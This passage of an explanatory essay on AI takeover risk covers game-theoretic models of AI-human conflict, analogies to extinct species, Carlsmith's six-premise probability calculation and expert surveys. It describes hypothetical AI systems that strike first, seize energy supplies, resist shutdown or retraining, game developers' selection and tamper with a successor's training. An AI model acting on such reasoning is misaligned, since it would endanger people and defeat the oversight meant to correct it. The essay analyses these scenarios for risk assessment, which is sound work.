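War is expensive, so an AI and humanity could both gain by avoiding it. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gets in the way. An AI company owns its systems and would rather replace one whose goals match its own by 40% with one that matches by 80%. An AI that expected this would have a reason to attack, and people who foresaw the attack would have a reason to strike first. With invented payoffs, the situation looks like this:

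| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the peace** | 3 each | AI 0, people 5 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5, people 0 | 1 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both prefer peace to war. Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A contract not to destroy each other would not help either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

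Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could then trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and courts could enforce each small deal. If the prospect of future trade raised each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 7, peace would be better than a surprise attack, which yields 5. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so the two sides would need some trust.

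Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to sell even if AI became better at every job. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might also pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, since people need energy too. An AI that could build its own chip factories might stop being short of chips and become short of energy instead.

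Yudkowsky adds that the example of the lawyer and the accountant compares trading with not trading, but not with taking what the other side has. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans but often found it more profitable to take their land. Property rights would have to make taking less profitable than trading, and a superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore those rights.

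Bargaining can also fail when both sides have something to offer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war to AI. Suppose the two sides are competing for resources worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the AI and 30 to people, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 50 and 70.

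If each side overestimated its own strength, there might be no such deal. An AI that thought its chance was 80% would demand at least 70, while people who thought theirs was 60% would demand at least 50. An expected shift in power could also cause war. If people expected the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year, they could hope to keep no more than 20 then, so they might fight now for an expected 30. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and keep growing. The two sides might also struggle to agree on limits such as sparing cities, since an AI may have no cities of its own.

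These models apply to AI whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has nothing to gain from negotiating with the ants. Treaties and markets might therefore prevent war in the early years but offer little protection against a superintelligence, unless it still needed people or cared about them.

### What happened to other species

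Gorillas have survived under human control partly because some people protect them and nobody has yet cleared all their forests. They have no equivalent of trade or law to rely on.

The number of horses fell sharply after cars and tractors replaced them, because many were no longer worth the cost of their hay. Nobody had to hate horses for this to happen. Soares points out that people keep many of the remaining horses because they like them. The example supports the fear that economic competition could shrink the human population, but also the hope that a little affection from AI could save some of it.

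Humans have driven other species extinct without meaning to. In the nineteenth century, billions of passenger pigeons lived across a wide range of North America, but hunting and the loss of forests still wiped them out, and the last one died in 1914. People are harder to exterminate because they can understand a threat, hide from it and store food.

Wanting to eliminate a species isn't always enough, either. A reader commented in The Argument, an online magazine, that people would gladly eliminate the malaria-carrying mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* but are nowhere close to doing so. But mosquitoes are small and breed quickly, while humans are large, reproduce slowly and need a lot of food. People also eradicated the smallpox virus in the wild by tracking down the last outbreaks and vaccinating around them, the kind of follow-up that RAND thought an AI would need.

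Boudry observes that parasites almost never kill off their hosts, but there are exceptions. A fungus that infects amphibians has wiped out dozens of species, and it survives because it also lives on species that tolerate it. Machines that maintained one another could similarly wipe out humans and survive.

### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, and about half of the people then alive would die on average. The notes count people as dead if an AI drastically changes their minds without their informed consent. They divide the risk of extinction roughly as follows:

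| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% |

Christiano's estimate is similar. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, not 99%.

John Clark Levin expects an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people would not wait passively while the AI's factories boiled the oceans. They would fight, and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin therefore thinks an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. Fatal airliner accidents are loosely analogous, since about half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

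Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions as calmly as is assumed in these calculations, because current systems often misbehave when they take on a confused or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Levin's argument about resistance is convincing if people still have armies and factories when they realise what is happening. It is weaker if they have already handed these over to AI peacefully, because they would have little to fight with and an AI would gain little safety by killing them. Their survival would then depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared about them at all and could spare the resources to keep them alive.

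## Do the two accounts support each other, and how likely is the whole chain?

In the power-seeking account, an AI seeks power because it plans ahead and expects power to be useful. Selection could produce similar behaviour in systems that never plan.

Suppose a few trading agents happen to reserve more computing power than they need. When a data centre fails, they keep working while other agents stop, so more firms copy them. After this happens several times, most agents hold large reserves, although none of them had the goal of gaining power.

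Thorstad objects to the power-seeking account on the grounds that few agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Under selection, though, aggressive power-seeking could become common even if it started in only one system in a thousand. But selection favours only as much power-seeking as helps a system spread. Firms might copy an agent that hoards computing power and delete one that tries to take over a bank, so selection would push towards extreme behaviour only where people couldn't punish it.

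Bostrom described a similar process in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a future population of minds that can copy themselves. Those that spend resources on art, friendship or leisure have less left for multiplying, so those that do nothing but work and reproduce come to outnumber them. Everything people value could disappear this way without anyone wanting to destroy it.

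Planning could also aid selection. If training accidentally produced an AI that wanted to survive, the AI could work out what its developers were looking for and provide it, making them more likely to copy the AI. Selection would then spread a goal that had originated in training.

However, copying the AI's behaviour might not copy its goals. Developers who liked its behaviour might train a new model on its answers, and the new model could learn to give the same answers without having the same goals. An AI that aimed to preserve its goals would therefore have a reason to tamper with its successor's training, and the tampering would give developers another chance to catch it.

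### Where the accounts pull apart

If one AI came to dominate the world, it could stop rivals from copying themselves, and selection among AI systems would largely end. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom calls a single decision-making authority at the highest level a "singleton" and treats one as a possible way to stop evolution from destroying what people value. That would help only if the singleton shared human values, and in the power-seeking account, an AI that doesn't share them could become the singleton. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI systems that designed their successors with foresight would also escape blind selection, even if several of them still competed.

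A policy that reduces the danger from natural selection can increase the danger from misaligned goals, and vice versa. If governments merged all advanced AI development into a single international project, they would remove much of the competition that the selection account depends on. But if that project built a misaligned AI, there would be no comparable system to oppose it. Encouraging dozens of rival developers would make it harder for one AI to dominate, but would give each developer more reason to neglect safety. Rules that apply to all developers, such as a shared ban on releasing self-replicating agents, avoid some of this conflict because they restrain competition without leaving the world dependent on one system.

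### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Chance that this and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
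| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

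The result is about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. This is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, because the premises could all be true without anyone dying.

Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without planning or any understanding of power. Companies now sell agents that make plans and carry them out, so this doubt looks weaker than it did in 2021.

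On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power in any situation. Building one that behaved well in the situations it met might be much easier. Training strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and ordinary tests would catch many faults before release.

Premise 4 has a higher probability because, if the first three are true, some careless developers will probably use dangerous systems, and their competitors will feel pressure to follow. But premise 4 requires only a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The probability falls back to 40% for premise 5 because disempowering humanity is far harder, and people might respond to smaller disasters in time to prevent it.

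Carlsmith called these figures unstable and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

### How much does one step matter?

Doubling or halving any one of the six figures doubles or halves the total. Each of the following illustrations changes one figure and leaves the other five as they were.

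| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100%, because the technology is certain to arrive | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80%, because safe systems are probably much harder to build | 10.3% |
| Premise 4 falls from 65% to 10%, because misaligned systems rarely seek power on a large scale | 0.8% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 10%, because people usually regain control | 1.3% |
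| Extinction, with a chance of 25% after disempowerment, replaces premise 6 | 1.4% |

The last row uses Greenblatt's guess about extinction after a takeover. It combines two people's rough judgements, so it is no more reliable than either, but it shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ.

The total depends more on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people can recover from failures than on how fast AI progresses. Even if premises 1 and 2 were both certain, the total would be 9.9%, because the remaining premises would still have to be true.

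Changing several figures at once can greatly change the overall probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

The arithmetic is sound if each figure assumes the earlier premises are true. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way, and may treat steps as separate when they share a cause. Thorstad notes, for example, that Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both draw support from the idea that power is useful for most goals. If that idea is wrong, both figures should be lower.

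Suppose an argument has three steps, and we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each step on its own has a 50% chance. The chance that all three happen is about 36.5%, because they are all likely in the same half of the cases. Multiplying the three 50% chances together would wrongly give 12.5%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and the chance of the third, after both, rises to 89%.

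People may also lower each figure because they dislike sounding certain. Someone who never goes above 90% would give ten certain steps a combined chance of only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by regrouping the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this check is weak, because someone used to thinking in six steps will tend to choose figures that match. Using fewer steps can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

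The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A developer might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition of planning might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. That holds only if the six figures are right, because an overestimate at any step could outweigh the missing routes.

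The calculation doesn't cover gradual displacement by systems that don't seek power. But we can't add a second figure for the selection account, because the two accounts share their last steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each account's opening steps have a 30% chance of occurring, independently of the other's, and that if either or both sets occur, there is a 20% chance that AI takes control and everyone dies. Each account alone gives 6%. Together they give 10.2% rather than the 12% we would get by adding, because both sets of opening steps might occur.

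Carlsmith had two broader doubts. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. And most of the people he talked to about the subject had already decided it was worrying.

### Surveys of experts and forecasters

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

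Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of this question inflates the danger. The survey also included a more neutral question, which asked researchers to assume that AI would outperform humans at every task and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, which gave human extinction as its example, still had a median of 5%, but its mean was only 9%. The framing may therefore have affected the high answers more than the typical one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of researchers gave the worst category at least a 10% chance on the neutral question.

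Another part of the survey bears more directly on the power-seeking account. Researchers judged how likely it was that some leading AI system would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less likely than not. The researchers answered before the Hugging Face incident and might answer differently today. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

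Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before hearing the speakers, and their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may also have contributed to the gap.

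More recent expert surveys cover mass death or smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, forecasters considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
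|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people but could leave seven billion alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower than these figures. A peaceful takeover would not count as a catastrophe. The forecasters thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt new safeguards before a catastrophe occurred.

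MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, set an even lower threshold for catastrophe of a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but with a threshold this low, the result is weak evidence about extinction.

Kauk put the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. When Kauk asked them for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI, a category that included power-seeking. Only 10% were competitive pressures, which included evolution among AI systems. Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. The gap between the two categories is therefore better evidence of how often people write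 about each account than of how likely each is to be true.

### What individual experts expect

Reports often call a person's estimate their "p(doom)", but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. It lists estimates of above 80% for Hendrycks, from 2023, and below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but doesn't say which outcome either had in mind.

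*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports some of the newest estimates explicitly about extinction, from Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The table also includes two widely quoted figures whose wording appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Person | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
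|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | A "catastrophic" outcome | No period given | 20% (in 2023) |
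| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | No period given | 10–25% |

Hendrycks's figure is at least 8,000 times LeCun's, so expertise in AI doesn't settle the question. People who work on the most advanced systems may know things that others don't, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Hendrycks also worries about misuse, accidents and AI systems that seek power, so his figure doesn't measure the likelihood of the selection account alone.

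Christiano's recent warnings are about takeover. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

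A week later, Christiano said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In the same interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Assuming that only such a system could take over, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once one exists. This inference is rough because he also said the risk would be well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

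Christiano earlier estimated around a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. If he still believes that, a 50% chance of takeover implies about a 25% chance of billions of deaths and a smaller chance of extinction.

Christiano's estimate is far above Carlsmith's original one. Carlsmith's first five premises, which end in disempowerment, would need to average about 87% each to have a combined chance of 50%. Carlsmith gave them probabilities ranging from 40% to 80%, and allowed nearly fifty years for what Christiano thinks could happen in three.
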